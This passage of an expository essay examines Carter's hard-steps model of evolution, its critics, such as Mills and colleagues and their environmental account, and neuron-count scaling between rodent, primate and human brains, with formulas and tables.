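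The result doesn't depend much on how the steps are modeled. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose chance of success starts near zero and rises with time, and to branching trees of possible routes where any of several processes could happen first. The branching case matters because there might be several routes to intelligence.

### How many steps?

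The average time left over is $T/(n+1)$, so dividing the time already used by the time remaining gives an estimate of $n$, the number of hard steps. If Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another 1.0 billion, $n$ is about 4. With 0.5 billion years left, $n$ would be about 8, and with 1.5 billion, about 3.

Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which left several billion years remaining and allowed only one or two hard steps. This surprised him because the fossil record seemed to show a steady climb towards humans through several tens of difficult steps. He considered two explanations. Perhaps the climate would make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun ran out of hydrogen, a possibility he saw in the ice ages. Or perhaps most of the apparent steps, such as the placenta, were unnecessary, and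 civilization could just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs. He preferred the second. Besides the final advance in the brain, his candidate for a truly hard step was the genetic code.

Later work on the climate favoured the first explanation. As the Sun brightens, Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with six fitting best. His six were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), complex cells (2.5 to 1.8 billion), sex (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion), and human civilization (now). He thought the first may have happened on Mars, which would leave five on Earth. Watson (2008) calculated a probability distribution for the date of each step, and arrived at a best guess of four steps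 and an upper limit of about ten.

These estimates are much less certain than the calculation suggests, because they depend on a single planet. If 4.2 billion years have been used and 1.0 billion remain, the probability of observers arriving when they did after $n$ hard steps is proportional to $n(4.2/5.2)^{n-1}$. This is highest at $n = 5$, but it is still nearly half as high at $n = 1$ and $n = 13$. Forecasts of Earth's future also vary, and Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. The upper figure would reduce the best estimate to about two.

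The spacing of past events is a second check on the model, and supporters think Earth's history fits. Mills and colleagues, who criticize the model, took five popular candidates for hard steps (life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans) and found gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, about the same as the time remaining. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that this match would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

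The match is a little too good, because the steps are spaced more evenly than random points on a line would be. With five steps, the gaps should differ from their average by about 0.7 billion years, but the gaps measured by Mills and colleagues have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. One explanation is that people choose their lists partly by the spacing. Mills and colleagues include photosynthesis but not sex, while Carter included both. With many major events to choose from, anybody who knows the model has a reason to drop a candidate that is too close to another, and a list chosen this way can't confirm the model.

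### Estimating the odds instead

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead fixed a list of up to four steps (life, complex cells, sex, and intelligence with language) and estimated the average wait for each. A step could therefore turn out to be easy in their model.

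Their method is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a set of weights representing what one believes before seeing the dates, and then increases the weight of values that predict the dates well. Because they knew so little about the waits, they gave every tenfold range the same weight. The shortest wait they allowed was about five minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was $10^{10}$ billion years. They defended the high upper limit by pointing out that if a step needs a particular combination of $N$ on-or-off features, the chance of hitting it at random falls as $2^{-N}$.

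To correct for observer bias, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that a planet completes all the steps before its window closes. Without this correction, very long waits would look almost impossible, because such steps would hardly ever happen in time. As the waits grow towards infinity, the corrected probability levels off at $n!/T^n$ instead of falling to zero. At that limit, all ordered dates are equally likely, as in Carter's model. The dates are therefore strong evidence against very short waits, but they hardly distinguish a wait of 100 billion years from one of 100 trillion.

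In one version with three steps, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life started 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence has only just appeared, with Earth staying habitable for another billion years. The prior probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of reaching intelligence was 27%. Updating on these dates reduced that probability to 0.2% and put about 94% of the final weight on odds worse than one in a trillion.

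The first of these results depends heavily on the dates, but the second depends more on the prior. The dates fit a long wait about as well as an enormously long one, so the weight on enormous waits depends on the prior's upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three steps, they would have to lower this limit to about 6 billion years before half of the weight favoured a better than 10% chance of intelligence. They consider so low a limit unreasonable. That seems fair for the origin of life, where nobody knows the route. It is less clear for the growth of brains, because biologists know that populations contain heritable variation for selection to work on. There, a prior that gives serious weight to waits of $10^{19}$ years needs more defence.

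They also changed other assumptions. In one test they allowed land vertebrates only after oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence only after land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. Fast steps then gained weight, but over 60% of the weight still fell on odds worse than one in a trillion. The *self-indication assumption*, the principle that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, did overturn the result, because it favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily. They set it aside because it would also favour almost any theory, however odd, that posits enough observers.

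Their conclusion about other planets also holds only if intelligence there depends on similar steps. Inference's *a lonely universe* compares this to applying experiments on crows to other planets, which works only if those planets have crows.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the model to predict that something, perhaps flares, makes planets around red dwarf stars far less suitable for complex life than Earth. Typical red dwarfs last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's window. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the $t^n$ rule with four hard steps would make each planet more than a billion times as likely as Earth to produce observers, and it would be very odd that we orbit a star like the Sun. Astronomers may be able to test this prediction, and if they found that the planets were suitable after all, that would be strong evidence against the hard-step model.

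Carter's model does not isolate the growth of the brain. In the three-step version, the wait for intelligence begins with complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, so the origin of animals, the first nervous systems, the mammalian brain and human language all count as one step. That step could be very hard because brains are hard to evolve, or because animals are, even if nothing after the first mammals was hard.

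### The stretch from rat to human

The model can be applied to a shorter interval, though this takes some care about where the interval starts. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was completed just now, 4.2 billion years after Earth became habitable. The other four dates are then random points on a line 4.2 billion years long. The last step follows the previous one within $g$ billion years if at least one of the four points lies in the final stretch of length $g$. Each point misses that stretch with probability $1 - g/4.2$, so

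$$P(\text{gap} \le g) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{4.2}\right)^4$$

This formula assumes that the starting point was itself a hard step. Ordinary evolution may instead have reached it reliably after some delay. If the last hard step became possible only at that point, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between then and the end of the window. With 1.0 billion years remaining, the chance that it comes within $g$ of the starting point is $g/(g + 1.0)$.

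A low chance counts against a hard step only if an easy step would have given the date a higher chance. The last column of the table therefore compares the hard step with an easy step that starts from the same point. For the easy step, it uses the average wait that best fits the date, so each figure is an upper limit on how strongly the date could favour an easy step.

| Starting point | Time ago (million years) | Chance of so short a gap if the start was a hard step | Chance if the start only made the last step possible | Most the date can favour an easy step |
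|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 600 | 46% | 38% | 1.1 to 1 |
| First mammals | 200 | 18% | 17% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Primate and rodent lines split | 80 | 7% | 7% | 5 to 1 |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 7 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 53 to 1 |

The two middle columns are nearly the same, so the result depends on how long ago the starting point was and hardly at all on whether it was hard. The date of human intelligence gives almost no evidence about whether the last step was hard if we count from the first nervous systems, but it looks like strong evidence that the last step was easy if we count from the split with chimpanzees.

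We count from seven million years ago because chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, not because anything in particular became possible then. If both had died out, we would count from the split with gorillas, and if Neanderthals had survived, from well under a million years ago. Any step looks quick if one chooses a starting point close enough to the end. The split between primates and rodents has the same weakness as a starting point, since people also picked it by looking back from humans and rats.

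The interval should start when the last step first became possible. As with Brooks's account of language, nobody knows when that was. If the step required an upright ape with free hands, a hard step so soon afterwards would be a big coincidence. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, note that animals have had bodies large enough for a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. If neither mammals nor apes were necessary, the interval starts at the previous hard step. If that was the origin of animals, the first row of the table is roughly right and the date of the chimpanzee split is irrelevant.

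The last hard step also need not be recent. Carter presumed in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* that the last hard step was the development of the large human brain, but easy steps can follow the last hard one. Suppose the last hard step was the general learning brain of the first mammals, and that its enlargement into a human brain was easy but took 200 million years. The hard steps would then have taken 4.0 billion years instead of 4.2, with the same 1.0 billion remaining, and the estimate of $n$ would change from 4.2 to 4.0. One planet is too little data to detect that difference, so this scenario, which the scaling argument requires, fits the model about as well as Carter's own.

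The model is more informative about a long series of hard steps. If five hard steps ended with humans, there is about a 7% chance that three or more of them fell within the last 500 million years, and about a 1% chance that three or more fell within the last 200 million. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall attribute to Hanson a similar limit of one or two hard steps in the last 500 million years. This is some support for premise 3 and counts against the idea that getting from a small mammal to a human took one improbable invention after another.

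Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found an exception to this limit. They simulated hard steps that a catastrophe could undo, for instance by wiping out every lineage that had completed the step. Such a step has to happen before the next catastrophe, so in the histories that succeed it happens quickly, however hard it is. Several of these steps can therefore happen close together. If more complex animals are also easier to wipe out, the steps come faster and faster towards the present, which looks rather like the last 500 million years on Earth.

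If lineages of large-brained apes last an average of 5 million years before they die out, and the final step has to happen within one of them, then it has about a 75% chance of taking less than 7 million years on the planets where it happens, even if the step is extremely hard. That would eliminate the 53 to 1 evidence for an easy step. This explanation is difficult to test, because the risk of a catastrophe is enough to speed up the successful histories, even if the fossil record contains no catastrophes. However, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall point out that there is no sign of brains repeatedly growing towards human size and being cut short.

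The dates alone aren't enough to show whether human intelligence was a hard step. They make a long series of hard steps after the first mammals unlikely, unless catastrophes caused the steps to happen close together. They don't rule out a single hard step, because the odds against it from the date are at most about 2 to 1 if the step became possible with the first mammals, and 5 to 1 if it became possible 80 million years ago. Someone with strong biological reasons to expect a hard step, or strong reasons to expect none, would have little cause to change their mind.

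Evidence that a step evolved twice would be much more informative. Humans were bound to find every step they needed in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages, so a second, independent origin is free of the bias that Carter described. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that a second origin would rule out extremely long waits for that step. Their example is multicellular life, which seems to have evolved more than 40 times. No other lineage on Earth has produced a scientific civilization, but some of the abilities that make one possible may have evolved more than once.

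## The reply that Earth was not ready earlier

Geologists can think of several reasons why an easily evolved intelligence might have arrived late, such as the shortage of oxygen, though Carter saw none. Mills and colleagues built on this objection to propose an alternative to the hard-steps model, in which none of the five popular candidates for hard steps was improbable and each happened fairly soon after the planet could support it. Jennifer Macalady, one of the four researchers, said in Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* that "humans arrived on time."

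They claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have refuted it. The alternative has to explain why each step seems to have happened only once, and why it happened when it did.

### How an easy step can look unique

When a trait evolved only once, biologists usually infer that it is hard to evolve. All living eukaryotes descend from a single ancestor, so complex cells look hard to evolve, unlike image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues describe three ways in which an easy innovation could also leave evidence of only one origin.

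The first lineage to evolve an ability may take the niche, since a newcomer's crude early version then has to compete with one that selection has already improved. Bacteria, for example, have two unrelated systems for getting energy from light. In modelling described by Mills and colleagues, Burnetti and Ratcliff found that one system gets more out of each unit of light and the other more out of each unit of protein. Neither can take over the whole niche, so both survive and leave no room for a third. On this account, the number of surviving origins depends on how many ways there are to divide the niche, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve the use of light.

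The first lineage may also change the environment for later ones. Life began without oxygen and probably could not have begun with it. Photosynthesis then added oxygen to the air, so life would have trouble starting again today even if it started easily the first time.

Innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have had other origins that died out without leaving a trace. Chloroplasts, the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis, descend from a bacterium that a complex cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had taken in a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Just three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, while the older group includes over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion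 years ago, nobody would know it had existed. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations are mostly very old, as one would expect if the traces of other cases had been lost over time.

These explanations work better for cells than for brains. Fossil skulls preserve the rough size and shape of the brain. In *Children of time*, Mussini (2023) searched the fossil record for extinct animals that might have been on the way to a technological civilization, and found no convincing candidate outside the groups that contain today's clever animals. Troodontids had the largest brains of any dinosaurs relative to body size, and by that measure they were about level with ostriches and chickens.

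Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins (humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees), and that our species then eliminated the others. But Neanderthals and modern humans probably inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor that lived well under a million years ago, so they would hardly count as two independent origins.

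A simpler reason not to infer much from our being the only such species alive is that we appeared so recently. Even if unrelated lineages reached human-like intelligence once every 10 million years on average, which would make it very easy by geological standards, the chance of a second case in the 300,000 years since we appeared would be only 3%. We do need to explain why no species got there during the previous 200 million years, and competition from humans can't be the reason.

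### Oxygen and the first large animals

Animals are the best case for the environmental account, because everyone agrees that they needed oxygen. Some bacteria were releasing it long before it accumulated. *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life on Late M-Star* (2026) puts the lag at about 700 million years, during which iron, volcanic gases and other substances reacted with the oxygen as fast as bacteria made it. Oxygen became a permanent part of the air between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation Event. According to Mills and colleagues, most estimates of oxygen in the long period that followed are between 1% and 10% of today's level, but some are as low as 0.05%.

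Experiments and calculations suggest that simple animals need between 0.1% and 1% of today's oxygen level. This range overlaps with estimates of how much was available. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2016 that there was enough oxygen for animals 1.4 billion years ago, 800 million years before this report's working date for the first animals. Planavsky and colleagues replied that there was no evidence for such high levels. If Zhang's group is right, lack of oxygen to breathe doesn't explain the delay, but if Planavsky's group is right, animals may have appeared soon after there was enough.

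Low oxygen might also have kept animals small without ruling them out. In an animal with no circulation, oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface. The largest sphere of tissue that can get enough this way has radius

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{6DC}{M}}$$

where $D$ measures how fast oxygen diffuses through the tissue, $C$ is its concentration at the surface and $M$ is how fast the tissue uses it. With typical values for a sluggish invertebrate, $R$ is about a millimetre at today's oxygen level and a tenth of a millimetre at 1% of it. A hundredfold rise in oxygen therefore allows a body ten times as wide, with a thousand times the volume.

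In an experiment with yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters evolved to be much larger with no oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. One interpretation is that when oxygen is scarce but useful, growing larger cuts off the inner cells from it, whereas cells that never use oxygen don't have this problem. Small amounts of oxygen may therefore have been worse for large bodies than none. However, Mills and colleagues note that the ancestors of animals probably had beating hairs, which yeast lacks, and could have used them to drive oxygen-rich water through a colony.

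The environmental account explains the timing of complex cells less well. These cells needed at most 0.4% of today's oxygen, and perhaps far less. Mills and colleagues think that much was available from the Great Oxidation Event onward. The oldest fossils that look like complex cells are about 1.65 billion years old, and the oldest that clearly belong to a living group are about 1.05 billion. The gap between the Great Oxidation Event and the first complex cells is therefore between 0.5 and 1.2 billion years, depending on which fossils are counted. *Prospects for biological evolution on Hycean worlds* (2025), a model of microbial evolution on ocean planets with hydrogen-rich air, uses the longer figure. Even the shorter gap is long if complex cells evolve easily once there is oxygen.

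Mills and colleagues could answer that oxygen wasn't the only thing missing. They list nutrients, temperature, salinity, ozone, ice ages and plate tectonics, among others. This is reasonable geology, but having so many conditions makes the account harder to test. Each changed at its own time, so one can nearly always find something that changed shortly before a given step. Researchers need to specify in advance what each step required, as Mills and colleagues themselves urge.

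### What could have held back large brains

The same approach applies to the 200 million years between the first mammals and humans. Mills and colleagues use the highest settlements to estimate that people need 53% to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently. An open fire needs about 88% to keep burning. Oxygen became reliably high enough for both at around the same time, some 200 million years before the first mammals. The table adds other conditions that might have mattered, with rough conventional dates where Mills and colleagues give none.

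| Condition | Roughly when it was met | Most it could explain of the 200-million-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen for humans and for fire | 420–400 Ma | None |
| Forests and vertebrates on land | 390–340 Ma | None |
| Warm-bloodedness | By the first mammals, or soon after | Little or none |
| Spread of flowering plants | 100–60 Ma | 100 to 140 million years |
| Large bodies among mammals | 66 Ma | About 134 million years |
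| Cooler global climate | From about 34 Ma | About 166 million years |

Only the last three rows have dates that could support this reply. Mammals were mostly small while the dinosaurs lived, and a mouse-sized animal can't carry a human-sized brain. After the mass extinction 66 million years ago, mammals quickly grew larger, and Mussini reports that their brains began to catch up about 10 million years later. This could account for two thirds of the wait without any improbable step. But the obstacle would have been other animals rather than the air or the oceans, and some of those animals were large enough for a big brain but never evolved one.

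Flowering plants made the land more productive, which might have helped animals feed a large brain. Mussini credits this idea to Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*. The idea would help explain why large brains were rare before about 60 million years ago, but not why humans took so long to evolve after that.

Schwartzman and Middendorf's climate explanation is that brains produce heat, which was easier to get rid of in a cooler world. Mussini thinks the evidence for this is weak. Parrots probably became clever before the cooling at the end of the Oligocene, about 23 million years ago, and did so in the tropics. Primates and elephants also evolved their large brains in warm places.

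A global trigger should have set off brain growth in many lineages at once, which we can check against whales and elephants. The *encephalization quotient* (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the average for animals of its body size, so a typical mammal has an EQ of 1. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had an EQ of about 0.5. Whales reached about 1.4 some 35 million years ago, and a further rise 15 to 20 million years ago led to the dolphins, which have EQs of 4 to 5. An early relative of elephants had an EQ of only 0.2 about 35 million years ago. Sustained growth in the elephant line began around 30 million years ago, and by 8 million years ago its EQ was probably about ten times higher.

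These dates are too scattered to have a single trigger, but they are all recent. Mussini counts at least eight lineages of social, tool-using animals that appeared within the last 100 million years, most of them in the last third of that period. He concludes that the only condition they all shared was a complicated social or physical environment, which has existed about as long as animals have.

### The long fuse

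Mussini therefore thinks that, once there were animals, intelligence mainly needed time to evolve. He starts from Bogonovich, who proposed a way to test whether brain size spread out at random. Suppose each lineage's relative brain size is equally likely to go up or down in any period, but can't fall below some minimum. Most lineages will stay near that minimum, but a few will end up far above it, so the largest relative brain size reached so far can keep rising even if nothing favours intelligence.

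The spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time. Suppose the spread is 1 unit after 100 million years and human-like intelligence needs a score of 4. About 6 lineages in 100,000 will then be above the threshold, so we should expect none among 1,000 lineages. After 400 million years the spread is 2 units, and about 45 lineages in 1,000 will be above the threshold. Success is about 700 times as common after four times as long, even though none of the steps was hard and conditions stayed the same.

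This is a *long-fuse* model, in which the chance of intelligence builds up gradually, whereas in a step-based model such as Carter's the chance of each step stays constant over time. Someone who knew only when intelligence first appeared could easily mistake a gradual buildup for one improbable step.

Random spreading alone seems too slow, however. Mussini reproduces a curve that Russell fitted in 1983 to the highest EQ known at each date:

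$$\ln(\text{EQ}) = 0.0135\,(531 - t) - 6.23$$

where $t$ is the time in millions of years ago. On this curve the maximum doubles about every 51 million years, from 0.17 at the first mammals to 2.6 today. Mussini's solution is that the number of species has also grown exponentially, so there were more and more lineages to do the wandering. The mathematics works out rather well. The highest of $N$ random scores with spread $s$ is about $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If $s$ grows as $\sqrt{t}$ and $\ln N$ grows in proportion to $t$ (here meaning time elapsed), the highest score rises in proportion to $t$. If the score is the logarithm of EQ, that gives Russell's exponential curve.

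This is less convincing than it looks, for two reasons. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the number of species grew exponentially or levelled off, and Mussini accepts that if it levelled off, the recent burst of intelligence would need a special explanation. The data at both ends of Russell's curve are also questionable. The oldest points use living animals, such as the lamprey and the coelacanth, as stand-ins for extinct ones, and the most recent points include three species of *Homo*.

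Mussini treats the final transition separately. Cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, evolved only once, but he points out that it took less than 10 million years after our split from chimpanzees. That figure has the same problem as every count that starts from the chimpanzee split. If the eight clever lineages have existed for an average of 20 million years each, they have had 160 million years in total and produced one civilization. An average wait of 160 million years per lineage would still be short compared with the billion or so years that complex life has left, so the transition would not be a hard step. But because of the observation selection effect, the average wait could be much longer.

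The long fuse supports premise 3 of the scaling argument because it removes the need for an improbable invention between small mammals and apes. But it weakens premise 1 because it gives another reason why intelligence could arrive late without being difficult to design.

### Hanson's objections, and the replies since

In his response to Mills and colleagues, Hanson distinguishes four kinds of event that could have taken up Earth's history: changes in conditions that must come before anything else can happen, processes that take a roughly fixed time, hard steps in Carter's sense, and cases where a system settles into one state early and never gets another try. He accepts that any particular step might have had to wait for oxygen or something similar, because we know too little to rule it out. His objection is about the pattern as a whole, including the roughly even spacing of the steps.

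Hanson also argues that the universe looks empty. By his estimate, a civilization that expands visibly through space appears only about once per million galaxies. If everything up to humans is easy, something between us and that kind of expansion must be nearly impossible, and Mills and colleagues don't discuss what it could be. They do say that searches for alien signals have covered very little so far. That could explain why we haven't found signals, but it is a weaker reply to Hanson, whose argument is about civilizations large enough to see without a careful search. An empty sky also doesn't show which step is improbable, so it is poor evidence about brains in particular.

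Hanson points out that the two models can be combined by applying Carter's formula only to the time after conditions became suitable. Suppose human-like animals became possible 400 million years ago, when oxygen reached modern levels, and will stay possible for another billion years. Humans then arrived 29% of the way through that window, which is early. The chance of finishing this early is 29% if one hard step had to happen within the window, 8% if two did, and 2% if three did. These results agree with Carter's model without the oxygen limit, which suggested that a single recent hard step is quite possible but a long series is unlikely.

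Mills and colleagues concede that geology might be what makes intelligent life improbable. They think oxygen was more or less bound to rise on Earth once photosynthesis existed, and cite models in which Earth's chemical cycles raise it without a special trigger. But a planet with a different mass or composition might absorb oxygen forever, or gain it too late. If most planets are like that, intelligent life would be rare even if no biological step was hard.

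*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) uses their model but looks for bottlenecks in the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to the two steps Carter proposed in 1983, and the symbolic language step would occur in the human lineage.

Much of the other recent argument is about the origin of life. Kipping, in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), calculated odds of 8.7 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth, if it began here 4.1 billion years ago. He corrected for observer bias, since if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) reaches a probability above 91% by judging the evidence as it stood before life began, when Earth was a typical lifeless planet. This omits Kipping's correction, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone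 who accepts Carter's reasoning. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) restates that reasoning and denies that life's early start shows how easily life begins.

### Looking at other planets

Mills and colleagues propose to test their account by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but photosynthesis that releases oxygen is hard to evolve, we should find many planets like the early Earth, with life but no oxygen, and few like the later Earth. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres like Earth's at every stage of its history should be common, with the oxygen-rich atmospheres on older planets. *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) examines how well a planned space telescope could determine when ozone, which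 forms from oxygen, appears on such planets.

The test would not work if planets needed life to stay habitable, because every old habitable planet would then have life, however improbable the origin of life is. Simulations in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) suggest that a lifeless planet with oceans and plate tectonics can keep a habitable surface for billions of years. Old, habitable planets without life could therefore exist, and finding many of them would count heavily against Mills and colleagues.

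Planets around red dwarfs are a less decisive test than they seemed in the discussion of Carter's model. The hard steps implied that something must make these planets unsuitable for complex life. *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life on Late M-Star* suggests that, at least around the coolest red dwarfs, planets receive too little of the light that photosynthesis uses, so oxygen might take too long to accumulate. Such a limit would confirm the hard-steps prediction, but Mills and colleagues could explain it just as easily.

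These observations would not show whether brains are hard to evolve, because a planet with nothing cleverer than a fish could have the same oxygen-rich air as one with apes. We could detect intelligence only through signs of technology, which Mills and colleagues predict will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If astronomers found many oxygen-rich planets and no technology on any of them, the improbable step could be the evolution of animals, of large brains or of cumulative culture. Alternatively, technological civilizations might not last long enough for us to see them.

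## Counting neurons in rats, monkeys and humans

Anatomists can test the third premise of the scaling argument, that the human brain is mostly a scaled-up version of smaller brains, by counting the cells in brains of different sizes. For a long time nobody had a reliable count for a whole human brain. Textbooks gave 100 billion neurons, usually without a reference. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that she and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists about this figure in 2007, and none of them could name an original source.

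The older way of counting brain cells is *stereology*. Researchers cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells in small patches and multiply up. Some parts of a brain hold far more neurons than others, so the choice of patches matters a great deal, and a single mouse brain can take a week or more. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that her own method amounts to turning the brain into soup. Its name is the *isotropic fractionator*, and it has four steps:

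1. Cut a preserved brain into its main parts, such as the cortex and the cerebellum, and weigh each one.
2. Grind each part in detergent. This dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, floating in a known volume of liquid.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly mixed, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so the number per millilitre times the volume gives the number of cells.
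4. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and find what share of the nuclei it marks.

If 100 millilitres of liquid contain 2 million nuclei per millilitre, and the antibody marks 60% of the nuclei, the tissue had 200 million cells, of which 120 million were neurons. The method takes a few hours for a small brain and about a month for a human-sized one. Mixing the tissue evens out the density of cells, but destroys all information about where they were and how they were connected. The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, including some in the part of the brain that handles smell. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores, treats these as too few to affect the totals.

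### Two rules for adding neurons

A *neuron-scaling rule* is the power law that links brain mass $M$ to the number of neurons $N$ within one group of animals:

$$M = aN^b$$

Brain mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons if $b$ is 1, and faster than that if $b$ is greater than 1. Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent (2006) studied six rodent species in *Cellular scaling rules for rodent brains*. A year later, Herculano-Houzel's group added six primates, from marmosets to macaques, according to BioNumbers' *Comparative cellular composition of the brain of the tree shrew and six primate species*. They found that $b$ was 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy.

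The difference comes from the size of the neurons, including all their branches. Glia and other supporting cells take up about the same space in every mammal, so a brain with fewer neurons per gram must have larger neurons on average. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) gives exponents for neuron density in the cortex, from which we can calculate how much larger. When the number of cortical neurons rises tenfold, the average neuron becomes only about 1.4 times as big in primates but nearly five times as big in other mammals.

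This is why brain mass is a poor guide when comparing a rodent with a monkey. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a brain of about 75 grams with 1.6 billion neurons. The capuchin monkey's brain weighs only 52 grams but has 3.7 billion neurons, including nearly four times as many in the cortex as the capybara has. The owl monkey and the agouti, a smaller rodent, have brains of similar size, but the monkey has about four times as many cortical neurons. Herculano-Houzel calls the capuchin's behaviour outstanding next to the capybara's. She is probably right, but this is a naturalist's judgement, and she doesn't cite any test that both animals have taken.

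### Enlarging a rat and a capuchin

A rat's brain weighs about 1.8 grams and has about 200 million neurons. A human's has about 86 billion, which is 430 times as many. With a rounded rodent exponent of 1.6, a rat brain enlarged to the human number of neurons would weigh

$$1.8 \text{ g} \times 430^{1.6} \approx 29 \text{ kg}$$

The capuchin needs only 23 times as many neurons. With a rounded primate exponent of 1.1, its enlarged brain would weigh

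$$52 \text{ g} \times \left(\frac{86}{3.7}\right)^{1.1} \approx 1.7 \text{ kg}$$

The human brains in the original count averaged 1.5 kilograms. Scaling a rat brain up to the human number of neurons with an exponent of 1.55 gives 22 kilograms. This figure is sensitive to rounding, because a small change in the exponent makes a large difference over a 430-fold increase in neurons. Herculano-Houzel gets 35 kilograms because she starts from the line fitted to all the rodents rather than from the rat. The heaviest known brains, those of the largest whales, weigh less than 10 kilograms.

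She fitted the primate rule without using any human data, so its result for humans is a real prediction. Under the rule, a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons. Azevedo (2009) counted 86 billion, 92% of that. The parts fit less well than the total. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons where the rule gives 61 billion, and the cortex has 16 billion where it gives 25 billion. So the human cortex, which people usually credit with our intelligence, has about a third fewer neurons than expected in a monkey brain enlarged to our size.

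More recent data cast doubt on the 30-kilogram figure. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives exponents of 1.29 for all non-primate mammals together and 1.13 for primates. Putting 86 billion neurons into its equations gives a brain mass of about 6 kilograms for a non-primate and 1.6 kilograms for a primate. A killer whale's brain weighs 6 kilograms, so a non-primate brain with that many neurons no longer looks impossible.

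The contrast is much stronger in the cortex alone. A non-primate cortex with as many neurons as ours would weigh roughly 18 kilograms according to the cortical equation, against 1.2 in a real human. This is more than the predicted weight of a whole non-primate brain with 86 billion neurons, because the two equations describe different brains. Large non-primates have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, where neurons are tiny, so a whale-like brain could reach 86 billion neurons with only a few billion in the cortex. If cortical neurons are the ones that matter, simply enlarging a rat's brain would not produce anything like ours.

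### How far to trust the counts

The human figure comes from very few people. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the original study used the brains of four men. From the published average and range he worked out that they had about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion neurons. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average man is wide:

$$86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 86 \pm 13 \text{ billion}$$

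Goriely could find only one other count, by the group of Herculano-Houzel's colleague Roberto Lent, which used five elderly women. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion, so the two studies' intervals barely touch. The women's brains were lighter, and adjusting for this would raise their average to 79 billion if the number of neurons were proportional to mass. But mass and number of neurons showed no clear relation among the five women. Goriely also considers age and undetected errors in the procedure, and concludes that nobody knows why the studies disagree.

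Lent (2025) defends the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stresses the difficulty of obtaining and preparing human brains after death, and recommends caution in using such numbers. That difficulty is a good reason for a small sample, but it doesn't make the average more precise.

The scaling argument still holds with this much uncertainty. If humans have between 61 and 99 billion neurons, a capuchin brain enlarged by the original primate rule would weigh 1.0 to 1.7 kilograms, while the original rodent line gives 21 to 44 kilograms. Goriely accepts that comparisons between species may still be valid if the same bias affects all of them, but he objects to basing scaling laws on such counts.

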